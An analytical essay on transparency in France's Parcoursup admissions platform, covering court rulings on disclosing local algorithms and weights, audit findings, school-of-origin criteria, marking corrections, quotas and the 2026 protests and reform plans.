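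The ruling upheld the statute and left the exception in place, but on a condition that required every institution to publish information about its local algorithms. The ministry claimed victory the same day in MESRI's *Parcoursup : Le Conseil constitutionnel confirme la constitutionnalité du dispositif Parcoursup* (2020), in which Vidal welcomed a decision that validated the way commissions examine applications. UNEF also had grounds to claim victory. It had lost in June 2019 because third parties had no right to anything about the local algorithms, and it now had both the publication duty and a constitutional right to administrative documents.

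On 15 July 2020, the Conseil d'État decided the La Réunion and Corsica appeals (no. 433296) and rejected the broader reading of some commentators, who had announced a right to the algorithms themselves. According to the Conseil d'État's digest of its rulings (2020), the admissions exception, read in line with the April decision, does not require institutions to publish local algorithms or their source code, or to release either to third parties.

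By then, the two universities had given UNEF reports on their criteria and their use of algorithms. According to a legal newsletter from the Ministère de l’Éducation nationale (2020), the court saw no need to rule on that part of the dispute and rejected the rest. Its editorial described the outcome as satisfying for the higher education ministry and complained about the "contrevérités" (untruths) surrounding the case.

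In the Assemblée nationale's *Transparence des algorithmes utilisés pour Parcoursup*, a written answer of 8 September 2020, the higher education ministry told a deputy that the Conseil d'État's July ruling had found that these reports met the constitutional requirements. The newsletter's account supports only a narrower reading, that the universities had supplied documents stating their criteria and their use of algorithms, so the court had nothing left to order on that point. It does not follow that any report, however brief, would satisfy paragraph 17. The ministry also said that it had issued a guidance note so that every programme could produce a report for the 2020 round.

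The table compares what applicants and everyone else would get under each set of rules. The first row shows the ordinary law as it would apply without the admissions exception, ignoring other secrets protected by law.

| Rules | Applicants before choosing | Applicants after the decision | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules on public algorithms | Rules of the main algorithms online; documents and source code on request | The same, plus the settings and weights applied to their own case | Rules of the main algorithms online; documents and source code on request |
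| Défenseur des droits, January 2019 (recommendation) | All information on how commissions process and assess applications, including weights | The same, plus the reasons for their own result | The same public information as applicants, but no individual assessments |
| Tribunal administratif de la Guadeloupe, February 2019 | The programme's published expectations | Criteria and methods for their own application, and the reasons | Algorithm, weights and source code on request |
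| Conseil d’État, June 2019 | Expectations and general criteria | Criteria and methods for their own application, and the reasons | General criteria; anything more only if the university chooses |
| Conseil constitutionnel and Conseil d’État, 2020 | Expectations and general criteria | Also the order and weight of the criteria | Expectations and general criteria; after the round, the criteria used and the extent of algorithm use, but no right to the algorithm or code |

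### Can the weights be separated from the judgment?

Parliament assumed that disclosing the weights would also disclose what the commission thought of an applicant, but Wegner and Toubon denied this. A commission's spreadsheet offers a way to test the assumption.

In the invented example, applicant A has 14 for school marks, 14 for the school's form and a final score of 13.8 under the 60/20/20 weighting. Even knowing the first two marks and the weights, A could not work out the qualitative mark without the final score. School marks and the form contribute 8.4 and 2.8 points, which leaves 2.6. That is 20% of the qualitative mark, so the mark must be 13. The weights therefore reveal the commission's opinion only in combination with an individual score. UNEF never asked for scores, and A already has a right to the reasons for the decision.

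Parliament's view makes more sense where a commission changes its weights after reading the files. It might start at 60/20/20, which puts C ahead of A by 14.0 to 13.8. After discussing the applications, its members might decide to give school marks more weight and move to 80/10/10, which puts A ahead by 13.9 to 13.5. The final weights then reflect what the members concluded about this year's applicants, so they are part of the deliberation, unlike weights fixed in advance.

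Even so, publishing the final weights would not reveal who argued for the change, or what anyone said about C. Outsiders have most reason to check a commission that adjusts its formula after seeing who ranks highest, since it could do so to favour a particular group. The analogy with examination juries has weaknesses too. The Cour des comptes doubted that the commissions were juries, because the head of the institution takes the final decision. It recommended repealing the admissions exception and publishing the algorithms used for the first sort.

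The April 2020 decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two cannot be separated. If a refused applicant may learn the weights, disclosing them cannot seriously harm the commission's deliberations. The decision also does not stop that applicant from passing them on to UNEF. A union could collect the weights from rejected applicants one programme at a time, so refusing to give it the same information directly seems to hinder the union more than it protects the deliberations.

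A better argument against publishing weights in advance is that a complete weighted scale could lead commissions to process applications entirely automatically. Two National Assembly rapporteurs, quoted in the ministry's written answer, found in July 2020 that the general criteria and the after-the-fact report together struck a satisfactory balance, and they warned of this risk, as Vidal had. The risk is plausible for a large commission short of time, and it would justify withholding the weights until the round is over. After that, it matters only if the commission plans to reuse the weights the following year, because publishing them would then tell the next applicants what to expect.

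## What has been published and changed since 2019

In July 2023 the Défenseur des droits considered its main transparency recommendation partly followed. The ministry had decided not to publish everything about how commissions process and assess applications, but it had strengthened programmes' duty to publish their general criteria in advance.

### General criteria before applicants choose

Programmes began showing these criteria before Toubon signed his decision. In its September 2020 answer to *Parcoursup - Discrimination due à l'établissement d'origine*, a written question from the deputy Clémentine Autain, the ministry said the criteria had been on the platform since 20 December 2018, more than a month before applicants could enter their choices. The decree of 26 March 2019 then added the requirement to the Education Code. Toubon had been questioning Vidal since July 2018, so his inquiry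 may have contributed to the change, but his decision cannot have prompted it.

The deputies Juanico and Sarles reviewed the results for the National Assembly in *Rapport d’information sur l’évaluation de l’accès à l’enseignement supérieur* (2020) and called the decree a first step forward. Under it, programmes list the parts of the file they consider, in order of priority. The ministry told another deputy, Grandjean, in *Fonctionnement de la plateforme Parcoursup* (2020) that it had also checked the entries for the 2020 round and asked some programmes to correct theirs.

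An ordered list of criteria addresses some of Toubon's complaints, since an applicant can see whether marks come before motivation. It would not have helped applicant C in the invented example. C's place depends on whether school marks count for 60% or 80%, and marks come first on the list in both cases.

From 2019, Parcoursup showed applicants how far down its list of applicants each programme had gone the year before. From 2020, it also showed each programme's quotas for scholarship holders and applicants from outside the area.

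### The argument over publishing weights

The Cour des comptes presented its findings to the National Assembly in February 2020, and Juanico and Sarles quote them at length. The Cour found that some commissions had ranked applicants on elements that their published expectations did not mention, such as the average mark in mathematics. In the large programmes under most pressure, it considered 98% of the criteria used easy to automate, mainly marks and the applicant's profile.

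The Cour described a "massive" move towards automation. By its count, a third of programmes used the ministry's spreadsheet, but they handled two-thirds of all applications. The ethics committee put the share of programmes at about half in 2019. If the software's ranking largely decides who gets in, keeping the weights secret hides most of the decision. The Cour therefore recommended repealing the admissions exception and publishing every programme's local algorithm. Failing that, it wanted the government to persuade institutions to publish voluntarily. In its survey, 64% of applicants favoured publication.

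In its November 2020 answer to Pinel, in *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, the ministry rejected the Cour's call for Parliament to change the law. It pointed out that the Conseil constitutionnel had since found that the secrecy of deliberations served the general interest. This is correct but does not answer the Cour, because the Conseil had allowed Parliament to keep the exception without requiring it to.

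Juanico and Sarles heard better objections. Katia Béguin, who chaired the conference of rectors, told them that programmes cannot foresee how varied their applicants will be. She argued that the single scale people wanted to see did not exist, because applicants, unlike exam candidates, have not all sat the same papers. The ministry feared that people would think the spreadsheet alone decided admissions, and argued that a fixed scale would leave commissions no room for judgment. The university presidents' conference preferred to explain the criteria afterwards.

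The two deputies sided with them. The deputies were satisfied with the existing balance and feared that a complete weighted scale would lead to fully automated processing. They argued that only people could deal fairly with unusual files. But they also noted that the law did not prevent a commission from publishing its criteria in advance, and they encouraged each discipline to publish as much as it could while still having people examine the files.

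Sports science had already published its scoring tool. At the university in Saint-Étienne, the scale for the sports science degree totalled 150 points, with up to 30 each for scientific subjects, literary subjects, sport, community involvement and the school's assessment form. The Cour noted with some surprise that the tool's publication had drawn no particular comment.

This example gives the deputies' worry some support. The head of the sports science deans' conference told them that commissions never read applicants' statements, because they lacked the time and thought the exercise too formal to reveal much. But the Cour found that motivation also carried almost no weight, on average, in other oversubscribed degrees and preparatory classes, most of which kept their weights secret, so keeping weights secret had not led those commissions to pay attention to the statements.

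Teachers' time seems to matter more than whether a programme publishes its weights. The preparatory classes at the Louis-le-Grand lycée in Paris received 15,000 applications for 450 places, and according to the lycée's head, two pairs of teachers looked at every file. They had about a month without classes to do this. For the programmes with the most applicants, software produced a first ranking but eliminated nobody. A law faculty with as many applications, whose teachers are still giving classes, could not easily do the same.

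### Reports after the round

Two months after the Conseil constitutionnel's ruling of April 2020, the education ministries issued a guidance note describing the report they expected every programme to write and link to from its Parcoursup page. The report's introduction states whether the commission used an algorithm. A table lists the criteria the commission applied, the parts of the file it used to assess them, and how important each criterion was. By default, programmes rate importance as "essential", "very important", "important" or "complementary", but they may give percentages instead.

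This template goes further than the ruling, which did not require institutions to publish the importance of each criterion. But a programme can still follow it without revealing its exact weights. In the invented example, the programme could call school marks "essential" and the other two elements "important" under either weighting, so a reader could not tell from the report whether C or A should have had the second place. If the report gave percentages, anyone who knew the applicants' marks could check.

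In *Parcoursup* (2026), the Société informatique de France, which represents French computer scientists, quotes the ethics committee as finding that even "minimal transparency" about the criteria for ranking and refusal "tarde à venir" (is slow in coming), after eight years of recommendations. The committee holds each programme responsible, not the national authorities. The society argues that commissions cannot lawfully keep withholding their criteria and that the government must make them comply.

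The ministry's higher education directorate had already told commissions, in its note for the 2026 round, the seventh since the ruling, to be transparent about their ranking methods. The committee gave a verdict on programmes in general, without specifying how many of the roughly 25,000 now on the platform publish nothing and how many publish something too vague to use.

Better monitoring might have answered that question. In January 2019, according to AEF info, the ethics committee proposed encouraging institutions to report to the rector every year on their local procedures, their use of the ministry's tool and applicants' requests for information. Each rector would then have known which institutions in the district had failed to report.

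### Who still used the school of origin

The ministry only partly followed the recommendation to hide where applicants come from. It concealed their addresses, except from programmes such as apprenticeships and those with boarding places, but left their schools visible.

According to the Cour, "up to 20%" of commissions for the most oversubscribed open-access programmes used the school of origin as a criterion in 2019. The figure is a maximum and applies only to these programmes, but it is often quoted without those qualifications. Pinel, for instance, cited it as 20% in a question to the minister. Juanico and Sarles, who repeat the figure, do not give the sample size or explain how the Cour identified these commissions. The method matters because a weight found in a spreadsheet is firmer evidence than one estimated from a commission's rankings.

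Even so, the finding is awkward for the ministry, which had told Toubon that it knew of no university programme that used the criterion systematically. Some commissions judged schools by reputation and others by their baccalauréat pass rate. The Cour thought the pass rate more objective, but it is a poor guide to how severely teachers mark, because a school with a high pass rate can still give generous marks.

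The ministry repeated its assurance in its answer to Autain, seven months after the Cour's findings, and pointed out that most university programmes with a decision-support tool used the ministry's own, which did not allow the criterion. This does not cover commissions that had built their own spreadsheets. The ministry added that neither the Défenseur nor the Cour had found any case of discrimination based on geographical origin. Toubon had indeed not ruled that any university had discriminated, but his decision records one Paris university's admission that some of its commissions had favoured every lycée in the city.

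The same answer included figures from Seine-Saint-Denis as evidence of progress. Between 2018 and 2019, offers to applicants from the department rose by 10.8% and acceptances by 13.8%. But the number of applicants rose by 15.3%, so offers per applicant fell by about 4%. These figures are not evidence against discrimination, but they do not prove it either, since the new applicants may have had weaker records or chosen more competitive programmes.

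### Can a commission correct for severe marking?

Juanico and Sarles report that strong schools tend to mark their pupils down and weak ones to mark them up, which creates a problem for commissions. In January 2019 the ethics committee raised the subject, but only as something to think about in the medium term, and it did not recommend that commissions adjust marks. The committee monitoring the 2018 Act later asked rectors to examine the actual differences between schools and how commissions dealt with them.

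The Cour proposed hiding the school's name from commissions and instead giving them a correction for each school, based on the gap between its pupils' average class marks and their baccalauréat results. If pupils do better in the exam, the school probably marks harshly. Juanico and Sarles included this proposal in their recommendations.

Suppose the three schools in the invented example have the averages below. The commission adds the difference to each applicant's school marks and uses the 60/20/20 weighting.

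| Applicant | School's class average | School's exam average | Correction | Applicant's school marks | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Paris) | 13.0 | 14.0 | +1.0 | 14 → 15 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| B (Seine-Saint-Denis) | 13.0 | 12.5 | −0.5 | 15 → 14.5 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| C (Versailles area) | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0 | 13 → 13 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

A moves from last to first, as with the flat bonus for Paris schools, but this correction rests on evidence and would work the same way for a school in Seine-Saint-Denis that marks strictly. However, B loses first place because of how other pupils at the same school did in their exams, even though B may have earned every point of that 15. The Cour itself acknowledged that the link between a school's level and its marking was only a tendency.

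A correction like this could also be indirect discrimination under the 2008 law. If generous marking is more common in poor areas, subtracting points will mostly hurt pupils who live there. An institution would have to justify the correction, and could do so much better with measured differences in marking than with a school's reputation, especially if every commission had to use the same formula.

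The baccalauréat reform planned for 2021 also posed a practical difficulty, because 40% of the final mark would come from school reports and from tests marked mostly by teachers at the pupil's school. Comparing class marks with the overall result would then partly mean comparing the school's own marks with each other. The Cour replied that enough final exams would remain for its measure to work, which is reasonable if the calculation uses only those exams.

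Two witnesses opposed the proposal for social reasons. Béguin said that some schools mark generously to give pupils confidence and help them into higher education, and she feared more of these pupils would drop out if commissions corrected for the generous marks. Jean Bastianelli, the head of Louis-le-Grand, said that knowing an applicant's school helped his staff find disadvantaged pupils. They trusted the judgment of partner schools, some of them in the *cordées de la réussite*, a national scheme that links lycées with higher education institutions. Without school names, he thought, commissions would stop taking chances on unusual applicants.

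Bastianelli's argument is good for selective programmes with such partnerships, but it does not justify giving the school's name to every commission. The platform could instead tell a commission that an applicant belongs to a recognised scheme, although this would not preserve the informal trust between two schools that he described.

### Mobility and scholarship quotas

Toubon had also asked why more pupils from Créteil were getting offers in Paris without more of them accepting. In 2019, when the whole region first counted as one area, 6.7% more Créteil pupils received a Paris offer and 11.6% more accepted one. The ministry attributed the rise to the single area, though part of it must reflect the growing number of applicants. Nationally, 12% more pupils accepted a place outside their home district, and the government introduced a €500 grant for lycée scholarship holders who did so.

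Juanico and Sarles found that vocational and technological students still had limited access to short technical courses. Quotas had little effect in the technician courses. Juanico and Sarles recommended creating more places in those courses, partly with money from unpopular programmes with unfilled places.

In October 2026 the Institut des politiques publiques, an economics research institute, published a note concluding that some programmes miss their scholarship quotas while certain applicants receive "excessive priority". According to RTL's *Parcoursup* (2026), the economists propose applying the quotas throughout the admission process and adjusting priorities as applicants respond to offers.

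Both problems can arise partly because the national algorithm does not update its call list when applicants turn down offers. If one applicant in five on a list holds a scholarship, and half of the scholarship holders accept their offers while 80% of the others do, scholarship holders will take only about 14% of the places. With the acceptance rates reversed, they will take about 29%. Updating the list during the round could correct for this, but applicants would find it harder to predict their chances from their position on the waiting list.

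### The protests of 2026

Parcoursup became a national political issue again in autumn 2026. From late September, pupils blockaded lycées, first around Paris and then in other cities, to demand better timetables, smaller classes and more teachers. *Algorithmes « discriminatoires », système « opaque et hypocrite »* (Carbonnet, 2026) reports that between 400 and 500 schools were still blocked on 5 October. The evening before, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had written to several ministers asking for, among other things, more transparency on Parcoursup.

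At first the government defended the platform. On 19 October it published the results of the 2026 round, which had a record 1,046,000 applicants and produced offers for 91.5% of lycée pupils (Boero, 2026, *Beaucoup pestent contre Parcoursup dans la rue*). These figures do not measure whether pupils wanted the offers they received or whether the commissions had ranked them fairly.

The government changed course a week later, on 26 October, when the education minister, Édouard Geffray, and the higher education minister, Philippe Baptiste, announced that a new system would replace Parcoursup in 2028. Their press statement, *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe* (Ministère de l'Education nationale, 2026), also promised 15,000 more places in higher education. A committee of pupils, teachers and ministers would design the replacement and make its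 first recommendations by the end of November. Parliament would hold a debate, and the government would introduce a bill if the reform required a change in the law.

When Lecornu convened the committee on 9 November, youth organisations refused to sit alongside far-right members of parliament and the UNI, a right-wing student union, according to Le Café pédagogique's *Comité Parcoursup* (2026). Journal du Net's *Les organisations lycéennes, étudiantes et syndicales quittent la réunion sur Parcoursup* (2026) described a mass walkout that included trade unions, and said they also objected to the presence of employers' representatives.

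Applicants in 2027 will still use Parcoursup, but the government has promised two changes. The first is that every programme's criteria will be public and understandable to everyone. Programmes have had to show general criteria since 2019, so this will be new only if it includes the weights or the detailed criteria that commissions add. The second is an explanation for every refusal, which applicants currently have to request. *Les lycéens ont gagné* (Boero, 2026) presents this as the main change for the transitional round. But open-access programmes put applicants on a waiting list instead of refusing them, so the promise will miss many disappointed applicants unless it covers those who never get off the list.

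### The Défenseur's new wording

On 18 November François-Noël Buffet, a former senator who had become Défenseur des droits in July, published his annual report on children's rights in the digital age. Its sixteenth recommendation is that the two education ministries guarantee effective human intervention in admissions, ensure that the criteria of local algorithms are actually published, and remove the school of origin as a criterion. LCP quotes him as saying that opacity stops applicants from understanding why they were refused and can hide indirect bias.

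Buffet's position on the school of origin goes further than the 2019 decision. Toubon had warned that favouring or disadvantaging applicants by their school's location could be discriminatory if it led to their exclusion, but he only asked the ministry to study a ban. Buffet asks for the criterion to be removed, whatever its effect in a particular case. He also refers to a risk of indirect discrimination, which fits the 2008 law better than Toubon's condition did. A commission could no longer defend its use of the school by saying it had only moved applicants down a waiting list.

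The word "remove" is ambiguous, however. The ministry could hide the school's name, or leave it in the file and forbid commissions to use it. Such a ban would be hard to enforce while the spreadsheets stay secret.

Buffet's wording on transparency is less demanding than Toubon's. Toubon had asked for legislation requiring all information about the processing and assessment of applications to be published before the process began. The new recommendation refers to the criteria of local algorithms but doesn't specify their weights or a date. A ministry could argue that detailed reports after each round would satisfy it. Buffet places more emphasis on human intervention, however. In 2019 Toubon found no fully automated procedure in the answers he received, whereas Buffet writes that the institution has regularly criticised the lack of effective human involvement in examining individual files.
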